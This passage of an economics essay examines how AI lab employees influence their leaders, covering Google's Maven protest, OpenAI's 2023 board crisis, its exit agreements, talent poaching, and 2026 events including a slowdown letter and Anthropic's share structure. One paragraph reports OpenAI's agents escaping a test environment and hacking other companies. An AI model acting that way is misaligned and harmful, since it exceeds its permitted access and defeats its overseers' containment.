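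In this model, meaning comes from colleagues, so a firm can create it without doing anything for the outside world. Staff could therefore become strongly attached to an employer whose mission was going badly. There is some evidence that commitment depends heavily on the workplace. According to HEC Paris's summary of a lecture by Besley, the strongest predictors of a sense of purpose at work include trust in management and pride in the organization, while occupation and political views explain little. These are only correlations, but trust in management would also make staff readier to accept a leader's account of why a decision was necessary.

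Producing commitment is hard, though. Cabrales and Hauk cite a survey of more than 540 employees in which only 28% felt fully connected to their company's purpose. But Ashraf and colleagues calculated that the program in which employees examined their own purpose had high returns for both the company and its staff.

### Protecting commitment and producing it

Leaders will protect a firm's mission only up to what a committed workforce is worth to them. In the example with a threshold of 49%, a firm whose staff are all motivated earns 0.0625 more per worker each year with its mission than without it, so an owner would abandon the mission only for an offer worth more than that. *Impact Trickles Down*, a model of firms that can reduce the harm they cause, suggests that workers may find it too expensive to influence large companies. Some firms in the model make moderate improvements to attract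 productive people who care about the harm. But these people would have to give up too much pay to persuade a large, high-output firm to improve, so the most productive of them leave instead.

Departures can weaken the protection for everyone who stays. Suppose 60 of a firm's 100 staff are motivated. If 11 of the 60 resign and people who care only about money replace them, the motivated share falls to 49%, just below the threshold, and the mission no longer pays. A leader who wants to keep the mission, or the extra effort that comes with it, has good reason to prevent those resignations. But if the leader won't change course, resigning to defend the mission may help to end it.

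The same figures show why leaders would invest in commitment. Moving from a half-motivated workforce to a fully motivated one raises profit by about 0.062 per worker each year, which is more than the mission costs. The owner gains this whether or not the mission does any good. Besley and Ghatak acknowledge that such motivation can take "darker forms", and suggest that propaganda in countries like North Korea may reduce the need for bonuses.

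Leaders might also spend less on the mission while keeping their commitment to it. Suppose 0.02 of the mission's annual cost pays for things staff can see, such as publishing safety research, and 0.03 pays for things they can't, such as turning down dangerous but profitable contracts. Even a fully motivated workforce gives the owner no reason to keep paying the hidden 0.03, because cutting it wouldn't reduce anyone's effort unless staff found out. The owner therefore protects what staff believe they are working for, which may be less than the mission requires.

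In the model by Besley, Ghatak and Xu, newcomers learn what the mission means from colleagues, so long-serving staff can pass on the original mission even if the leaders have lost interest in it. In Cabrales and Hauk's model, the firm decides how much to spend on fostering a sense of purpose, and it could presumably use that money to promote a new version of the mission. A lab where newcomers learn mainly from experienced colleagues should therefore be harder to redirect than one where they learn mainly from its leaders, even if staff at both are equally committed.

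## AI labs from 2018 to 2025

Staff have twice made a leading AI company reverse a major decision. Google gave up a military contract in 2018 after thousands of employees protested. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, then reinstated him after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. But OpenAI's staff overruled the directors responsible for protecting the company's mission, and many employees had a financial stake in the outcome, so it is hard to tell whether they used their power to defend the mission.

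### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In September 2017, Google won a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to label people and objects in drone footage. Google tried to hide its role by working through another contractor, according to The Intercept (2018). Most staff outside the cloud computing division didn't find out for five months, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018).

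The contract became public knowledge in March 2018. Gizmodo (2018) reported that by May nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition against it and about a dozen were resigning. On June 1, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. Later that month Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, but not other military work.

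In Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model, an employer might drop a project its staff dislike because it foresees their loss of enthusiasm. Google's managers apparently didn't foresee it. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who resigned that April, told Bloomberg that they seemed surprised by the reaction. This fits Gerhards's experiment, in which people playing employers overlooked how much a shared mission mattered to workers. The months of secrecy fit the example of the employer that quietly switches projects and loses nothing until staff find out.

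Lost enthusiasm among staff probably wasn't enough to change Google's mind. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but Google expected it to bring in $15 million and grow to as much as $250 million a year. If the 4,000 people who signed the petition each produced $500,000 a year for Google, a 0.75% fall in their output would cancel out the $15 million, but it would take a 12.5% fall to cancel out $250 million a year. Most of them worked on products unrelated to drones, and the study of procurement officers suggests that people in that position barely slow down.

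Nine engineers had posed a more direct threat earlier that year by refusing to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically isolates a customer's data and would have helped Google win sensitive military work. Google's top technical executive agreed to postpone it. Van den Steen's model predicts this kind of disobedience from people who care a great deal about their work and think the plan is wrong. But the feature wasn't very difficult, and Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. The nine probably mattered more as an example to their colleagues, since current and former employees described their boycott as a catalyst for the larger protests.

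Google's concern for its public image explains the decision about as well. Before the details leaked, Fei-Fei Li, a senior scientist in the cloud division, warned in an email that the press might accuse Google of secretly building AI weapons. She advised colleagues to be "super careful to protect these very positive images", according to Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018). Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) reports that Greene, when she announced the decision, said the backlash had been bad for the company. A paper summarized in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* credits both workers and the media. Workers leaked information, the press reported it, and more workers signed the open letter. Because staff helped to create the bad publicity, we can't easily separate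 its effect from the effect of their protest.

The protesters wanted Google to stay out of "the business of war", and they got most of that, but they had much less effect on how the military used AI. The Intercept (2019) reported that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Someone who cared about their own part in the work, an action-oriented altruist in Francois and Vlassopoulos's terms, would therefore have gained much more from the protest than someone who cared only about how the military used AI.

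Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributed the success of protests like this to a shared culture and to the scarcity of people with the right skills. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. The AI workers may have had stronger principles, or they may just have been able to find another job more easily. Belfield also wondered whether the next generation would absorb the same values once the field outgrew a few small academic conferences. In Besley, Ghatak and Xu's model too, newcomers may not absorb existing values if they have too few experienced colleagues to learn from.

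In February 2025, less than seven years after making it, Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its public website (Nolan 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Belfield had listed internal mailing lists and chat rooms among the tools that let staff organize. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said Google later shut down many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought layoffs had weakened the staff. Google's leaders, too, had apparently learned from 2018, and made the next protest harder to organize.

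### OpenAI, November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors ran the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, and the company's rules required them to put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

By Monday, about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. The number passed 700 that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), and reached 747 out of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). On Tuesday night the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

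The OpenAI staff's threat to resign was stronger than most because they could have carried on much the same work at Microsoft, with the same colleagues and leader. In their letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, they told the board that Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, then publicly promised to match their pay. Acting together also gave them far more power than staff who merely lose enthusiasm.

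The staff may have been disciplining the board, since many of them may sincerely have thought it was wrecking the mission. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and objected to how they had carried out the firing. They also complained that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The directors had a point, legally and logically, because a nonprofit that exists to make AI safe for humanity might have to close a company that was making it dangerous. Staff who believed that OpenAI was humanity's best hope would disagree. Van den Steen calls this kind of open disagreement differing priors.

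They also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected no sale, or a lower price. Thrive implied that it would go ahead only if Altman returned, according to a New Yorker investigation cited in *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*. The sale resumed after he returned, and The Information reported that the investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock. Divided equally among 770 people, that would be about $1.3 million each, although former employees and other investors could sell too.

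Shares like these reward staff when the company does well, whatever happens to its mission, so they give staff a reason to resist a board that puts the mission first. But money probably can't explain all 747 signatures, because many staff had joined OpenAI within the past year and would have had few shares to sell. The obvious way to test this would be to compare when each person signed with how many shares they held, but nobody has published that data.

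Recent hires had another reason to support Altman. They had chosen to work for a company he led, presumably because they agreed with him, as staff do in Van den Steen's model of vision. If loyalty to Altman was the main motive, staff who had joined before he became chief executive in 2019 should have been slower to sign. But 97% of the company signed within a day or so, so any such difference would be hard to detect.

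Some of the people who signed had helped cause the firing. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, had told Altman he was fired, then signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had raised concerns about Altman's management with the board, yet she was the first to sign, according to Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, as retold by China Entrepreneur magazine in *How did a CEO dismissed for "lack of trust" return to the board?* (2026). Murati later testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

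It can make sense to sign such a letter while thinking that the board was right. Suppose an employee values OpenAI without Altman at 100, OpenAI with Altman at 80 and an OpenAI that everyone has left at 10. Before anyone signs, the employee would rather keep Altman out. Once 500 colleagues have threatened to go, the first option has disappeared, and the employee signs to get 80 instead of 10. The last 200 signatures therefore reveal much less about what people thought of Altman than the first 500. (Murati wasn't following a crowd, but she was interim chief executive that weekend and may have seen earlier than most that the company was falling apart.)

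South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that investors were also pressing for Altman's return. Their pressure alone might have been enough, but the staff's threat and the investors' money depended on each other. Without Microsoft's offer, leaving would have been expensive for the staff. If the staff had been willing to work for somebody other than Altman, investors would have had less reason to insist on his return.

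Besley and Ghatak suggested that a board of trustees could safeguard a mission when staff can't see what leaders are doing. OpenAI had such a board, but when it removed the company's leader, staff would not work without him, and the board lasted less than five days. Such a board needs the staff's trust, or at least enough evidence to convince them, and OpenAI's directors gave almost no public explanation for the removal.

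### The price of speaking out, 2024

Six months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of the staff most worried about safety, resigned. They had led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Holmes noted in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that Altman again had to answer accusations that he was not worried enough about safety. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

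When OpenAI announced the team in 2023, it promised the team in writing 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. After the resignations, the journalist Jeremy Kahn, citing people familiar with the team's work, reported that it had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company.

The models predict that staff who cared about outcomes would leave OpenAI when another employer offered a better way to pursue the mission. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* attributes other safety researchers' moves there to Altman's push to commercialize quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that summer that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of OpenAI's most advanced systems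 had left. But some departures may have had other causes. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and could hardly have expected to keep working for him as before.

Most people who left said little about why. One reason became public in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than a year's salary. The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed. Belfield had warned in 2020 that tech companies' use of nondisclosure agreements limited what workers could say even after leaving.

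Employees who signed the agreement could resign and keep all their shares, but they could not criticize OpenAI without risking that money. This let OpenAI's leaders lose an opponent without facing public criticism. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he had about $1.7 million in shares at stake, most of his family's wealth. If an employee in that position thought that speaking freely would raise the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point, they would have to value that outcome at $170 million or more to justify losing $1.7 million on those grounds alone. Few people value anything that highly in the economists' sense, so someone who refuses to sign is probably acting on principle rather than weighing the consequences.

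OpenAI backed down within days of the agreements becoming public. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI released most former employees from their promises. In April 2025, according to *Former OpenAI employees accuse Altman of lying* (Cailian Press, 2026), twelve former employees asked a court to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. They might not have dared to do this under the old terms.

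Publicity changed OpenAI's behavior here, which the resignations had apparently failed to do. But changing the exit agreements barely affected OpenAI's business, whereas giving the safety team a fifth of the company's computing power would have slowed down its products. The reversal is therefore evidence that former staff could embarrass the company into a small concession, but much weaker evidence that they could change its priorities. Given the earlier agreements, outsiders also shouldn't take the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 as a sign that they were content.

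### Missionaries and mercenaries, 2025

In June 2025, Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had been making "giant offers" to OpenAI's staff. *Altman Slams Meta Over 'Crazy' $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers* (Abdullahi, 2025) described his complaint about the size of the signing bonuses. Meta privately disputed the $100 million figure, and one of its executives said that only a few senior people were getting very large offers, in complex packages rather than cash. According to EMARKETER, Wired reported packages of up to $300 million over four years.

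Altman claimed that Meta's offers had failed, but Meta hired four OpenAI researchers before the end of the month (Nusca and Sternlicht, 2025, *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort*). The Decoder soon named seven who had moved to Meta. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home. Altman wrote to staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries" and that Meta's methods would lead to "very deep cultural problems", according to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful'*.

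In the same message, he said that OpenAI was reviewing pay for its whole research organization (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button*). He also told staff that OpenAI's stock had "much more upside" than Meta's (Nolan 2025, *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive*), a financial appeal that mission-driven workers presumably wouldn't need.

Under the 2005 model, a lab has to raise pay by as much as outside offers rise, even if its staff are as motivated as ever. The pay review therefore doesn't prove that the mission had stopped motivating staff, although commentators treated it as proof. If a researcher values OpenAI's mission at $200,000 a year, that is 40% of a $500,000 offer, 4% of a $5 million one, and about 0.3% of one worth $75 million a year ($300 million over four years).

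Outside offers did rise about this fast, at least for a few people. In 2018, AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, according to a New York Times article that Belfield cites. By early 2025, standout researchers were getting $5 million or more. The people companies want most are very scarce. Fortune (2025) cites estimates that only about 2,000 people in the world can advance the most capable language models.

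If OpenAI's turn toward products had made its mission worth less to staff, the company would have needed to raise pay even without Meta's offers. The timing suggests Meta was the immediate cause, because Chen and Altman reacted within days of the departures. But a fall in motivation could also have contributed, since critics inside and outside OpenAI had already accused it of neglecting its original purpose. Chen seems to have thought the mission needed some attention. He told staff that the company had become too focused on product releases, and that its "main quest" was to develop artificial general intelligence.

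Chen promised to fight to keep people, but not "at the price of fairness to others", and Altman said that any raise would not go only to the people Meta had picked out. If a lab pays its researchers roughly equally, a raise meant to keep its mercenaries also goes to missionaries who would have stayed for less. This is good for the missionaries, but it also gives them another reason to stay whatever happens to the mission, which leaves the lab's leaders some freedom to damage it without losing them. In the example of the two lab employees on $300,000, the more committed one could put up with a lot of damage to the mission before another job looked better.

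### Whether lab staff accept less than they could earn

Some lab staff have refused more money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2025 that many of his employees had turned down offers from Meta and that some wouldn't even speak to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Leaders have an interest in making claims like this. The Decoder suggests another reason Anthropic lost few staff, which is that Meta's recruiters reportedly weren't targeting it much.

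Even a well-documented refusal is hard to interpret. Someone who stays at a lab for $5 million a year instead of taking $75 million at Meta seems to give up $70 million, but the difference is only $25 million if the $5 million is all in shares that the researcher expects to rise tenfold. To someone who is already rich, another $25 million may matter less than pleasant colleagues. The models measure motivation in money, so it looks larger in people to whom extra money matters little.

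Someone who turns down an offer may still leave later. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had turned down a pay package from Meta that could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta two months later.

In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's engineers were also eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. This ranking fits with Anthropic's staff being the most committed to their employer's mission, but DeepMind, part of one of the world's largest companies, did almost as well, and Anthropic's fast-rising shares gave employees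 a financial reason to stay. The figures don't include what the people who stayed could have earned elsewhere.

Self-reported motives are weak evidence. Semafor and G42 surveyed 750 American AI professionals and concluded that pay mattered less to them than advanced projects, freedom to experiment and a sense of contributing to something bigger. G42 is an AI company, and most of those surveyed presumably did not work at the handful of labs whose staff receive nine-figure offers. Respondents also didn't have to give up any pay to say that it mattered less.

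People have long argued about whether a lab that emphasizes safety should pay less or more than its rivals. People who care about safety should be willing to accept less to work there, but there are fewer of them, and they are worth more if they work harder on things that managers can't measure. Skeptics reply that researchers at this level are already driven, so belief in the mission can't add much effort, and that a company can insist on believers without paying extra for them. SpaceX, for example, expects recruits to be passionate about its goals, and they put up with hard working conditions.

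Whether a lab can pay less than its rivals depends largely on how many people it needs, as with the nonprofit hospital that had to pay all its nurses the full rate to fill its last jobs. If 200 of the world's 2,000 top researchers would accept less to work at a safety-minded lab, one that wants 150 of them can pay less than its rivals, but one that wants 400 can't. So a large lab may pay well even if a core of its staff is strongly committed, and low pay at a small lab would be better evidence of commitment.

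Nobody has published a study of AI labs that compares job offers made to the same person, as Stern did for scientists. Such a study would settle more of this than any of the evidence so far. It is reasonable to think that some lab staff accept less than they could earn, but there is no good estimate of how many do or how much they give up.

### Scarce staff and "true believers"

Perhaps the size of the sacrifice matters less than how hard the staff are to replace. *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay from January 2025, argues that the people who build AI have more power over it than chief executives do. It cites one expert's estimate that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but acknowledges that the number has since grown. Replacing such people takes years, because many need the equivalent of a doctorate. Losing them could therefore destroy a lab,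 whereas most tech companies could find thousands of people to fill a typical role.

According to the essay, lab staff have used this power to oppose military contracts, ask the American financial regulator to investigate their own company, demand more protection for whistleblowers and bring back a fired chief executive. The essay argues that employees care more than leaders about the risks of AI and have less to gain from a higher share price. The 2023 share sale is a reason to doubt that they have less to gain. These actions also include both protests against leaders and a revolt in support of one. Scarcity explains why both kinds succeeded, but not why staff chose one or the other.

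The author concedes that this power has limits. Training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and leaders control the budget. Perhaps no single employee could stop the release of a dangerous model. Some people have resigned after failing to change their company's direction, and others with similar ideas have replaced them. To make staff less dependent on resignations, the author suggests that they elect a board representative or form a works council, a body through which employees in some countries advise management. Such a representative might have told OpenAI's directors, before they fired Altman, how staff would react.

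The essay also urges staff to resist the temptation at some labs to hire only "true believers", who will be less critical. This fits Landier and colleagues' finding that a leader surrounded by people with the same preferences has less reason to follow unwelcome evidence. It also complicates the case for paying less. A lab that uses low pay to screen out mercenaries may get people who care more about the mission, but some of them will believe in the lab or its leader, and they are the least likely to notice when the leader's plans diverge from the mission.

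The author discloses being a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade. Start-up investors benefit when talented people leave large companies to found new ones, which the author praises as a way for staff to act on their values. Investors may also prefer employee pressure to regulation, and the author argues that staff can act much faster than governments can legislate. Lab employees the author consulted confirmed the main argument, though they too had reason to like the idea that they were the most powerful people in the industry. These interests don't make the argument about scarcity wrong. But scarcity gives staff power only while they remain hard to replace, and Belfield warned in 2020 that a growing supply of trained people could weaken their position unless demand grew as fast.

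## AI labs in 2026

In 2026, staff at AI companies protested against a military agreement, asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible, and resigned over safety. Their leaders often moved in the same direction at about the same time, so it is hard to tell who influenced whom. Two other changes affected how much staff objections could matter. Anthropic sold shares to the public, which made thousands of its employees rich, and AI models took over much of the work that leaders used to need people to do.

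### The Pentagon and a call to stop doing good work

In February, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of military contractors' work. A court ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, though the litigation was ongoing in October.

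OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement. Altman admitted the agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Pressure from staff may have led to this concession, but many customers were angry too, and OpenAI kept the agreement.

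In March, a user of an online forum urged OpenAI's employees to stop doing their jobs well. One commenter defended the idea against the charge that it was dishonorable, arguing that most engineers probably work for money and never promised to adopt the company's vision. Even those who believe in OpenAI's mission, the commenter said, have no duty to defer to Altman about what benefits humanity. The commenter added that an employee who stayed might become a whistleblower or gain influence through office politics.

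Withholding effort can hurt an employer more than resigning does. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $2 million a year, and the lab needs three months to find an equally good replacement. If the researcher resigns, the lab loses $500,000 worth of work. If the researcher stays but does only 60% as much, the lab loses $800,000 worth of work in the first year and keeps paying a full salary. The researcher also gives up much less by staying, at least until a manager notices.

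But a hidden slowdown gives leaders little reason to change their minds. In Besley and Ghatak's 2005 model, a leader drops an unpopular project because she foresees the loss of effort. A manager who saw a researcher's results decline in April could blame the researcher or a hard problem, and not connect the decline to the Pentagon. Employees who announced their slowdown would make the reason clear, but would also show managers whom to watch. The post may have been more useful as a warning than as a plan, if it led OpenAI's leaders to expect less effort after the next such decision. There is no sign that many employees followed the advice, but there wouldn't be if they hid the slowdown well.

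The advice also suits some jobs better than others. Someone who makes models more capable can slow down without harming the mission, if they think the company is moving too fast. A safety researcher who slowed down would harm the mission, like a nurse who neglected patients to punish a hospital. People who do bad work are less likely to be promoted, so the advice conflicts with the plan to gain influence through office politics. If only the most principled employees held back, the others would end up with the senior jobs.

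### A letter that leaders signed too

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, asked less of the companies. It said that society may need more time to deal with new risks, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development across the field. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the first signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total number of signers as 1,324.

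The letter didn't ask the signers' own employers to do anything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but pointed out that it was about preparing for future coordination, not changing pace now. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory environment. Anthropic had recently suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials' concerns had delayed the full release of an OpenAI model.

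A simple example shows why staff might write to the government instead of their own leaders. Suppose there are two labs, and each gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both slowed down. Even staff who cared only about safety might not want their lab to slow down alone if they expected a less careful rival to overtake it. They and their leaders can agree on asking for outside help, and the leaders give up very little by asking.

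Several leaders also signed the letter. Willison lists Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had since co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Staff need little courage to sign a letter that their chief executive has also signed, so their signatures are weaker evidence of commitment than signatures on a letter that leaders opposed would be.

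The week before, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He also said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so society has time to prepare.

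Leaders went further in the fall. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported on September 9 that Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei called for a slowdown that month, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis backed the call.

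In his November 30 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but opposed a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

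The most likely explanation is that many people at every level already agreed, and the July break-ins made the subject urgent. If staff had influenced their leaders, we might expect the leaders to have resisted at first and given in later, but chief executives were among the first to sign. Leaders may instead have influenced staff, and a breakdown of the signatures by company and date would help to test this.

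The count also provides little information about employees who didn't sign. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees by the end of September. Even if all 1,134 first signers had worked there, almost four-fifths of its staff would not have signed. By comparison, 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter supporting Altman in 2023.

The November measures went beyond what the letter had asked for, but they may have required little sacrifice. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Employees who wanted a real slowdown could see the delay as a first step, or they could accept it and stop pressing for more. Lab leaders may also have commercial reasons to want rules that bind their rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture".

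### Two resignations and a colleague who stayed

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February, writing in a letter that "the world is in peril." Jacob Coxon's resignation on September 8 got much more attention. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage of training a model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. When he left, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives."

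The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at more than 10%, and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considered the risk from current models low and, unlike Coxon, stayed in his job.

Two people can agree about the danger and reasonably make opposite choices, because their jobs affect it differently. Suppose Coxon thought that a year of his work on more powerful models raised the chance of disaster by a hundredth of a percentage point, and Hubinger thought that a year of alignment research lowered it by the same amount. Coxon would then reduce the risk by leaving, while Hubinger would increase it if he left. In the 2005 model's terms, Coxon's motivation has become negative, while Hubinger's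 is still positive.

If others reason the same way, dissenters will leave the teams that make models more powerful and stay on the teams that study safety. The people who build the next model will then be those who worry least about it. This would weaken the restraint on leaders even if most of the company's safety researchers stayed and said what they thought.

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. So he seems to have lost faith in what the company could do under pressure more than in its leaders' motives. Some skeptics suspected his resignation was a publicity stunt before Anthropic's stock market listing. State of AI found this implausible, because no bank selling the shares would want Anthropic's head of alignment science to say, weeks before investors had to decide, that the company had no plan.

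Neither resignation visibly changed a decision. Amodei called for a slowdown in the month Coxon left, so Coxon may have had some influence, but Amodei had already signed the July letter. Amodei also said no incident had prompted the training delay in November.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and some prominent members of that community have now broken with the company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed."

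These are the impressions of a few people, and former staff may be more critical than those who stayed. But the split is worth studying because the two sides started with similar values. The people inside may know more about the company's safety work. They may also have joined because they were already more optimistic, or they may avoid bad news about a project they depend on, as in Bénabou's model. Comparing what the two groups believed before anyone joined the company could help tell these explanations apart.

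### Who gets a vote at Anthropic

Anthropic published the prospectus for its listing on October 26. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose. Staff can appeal to this written obligation, but they would find it hard to prove a breach because leaders can defend many decisions as a reasonable balance.

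Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate control of the company from a claim on its profits:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
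| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The founders can therefore outvote everyone else in most shareholder votes. Any four of the seven can direct their joint vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). The filing calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

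Anthropic's trust is the main formal check on its founders. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the filing says they are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and a fifth seat is empty. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support this. The trustees will probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a safety decision looks wrong.

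Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If that is right, overruling the trust must be one of the "certain limited matters" on which employees can vote. Employees could then protect the trustees by refusing to vote with the founders. But they couldn't join the trustees to outvote the founders on general matters, because the founders hold 50.1% of those votes.

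If directors elected by the trust removed Amodei, staff loyal to him might help the founders take power back from the trust, without having to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did. How well the trust protects the mission could therefore depend on whether employees believe the trustees or the founders.

Commentators disagreed about how frank Anthropic's IPO filing was. State of AI had predicted it would describe the dangers of AI mainly as legal and reputational risks. The filing did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, thought the company wanted every investor to know about these risks. Mowshowitz thought the filing mentioned them only briefly and played down both the danger and how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

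Mowshowitz also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the six-week training delay, which Anthropic undertook alone. Mowshowitz may still be right about slowdowns that would require a larger sacrifice.

### What sudden wealth does to dissent

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. At the listing, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start. Critics quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) expected going public to test that commitment. Public investors can't outvote the founders, but they set the share price, and most employees' wealth now depends on it. Some stock market pressure may therefore reach Anthropic's leaders through their staff.

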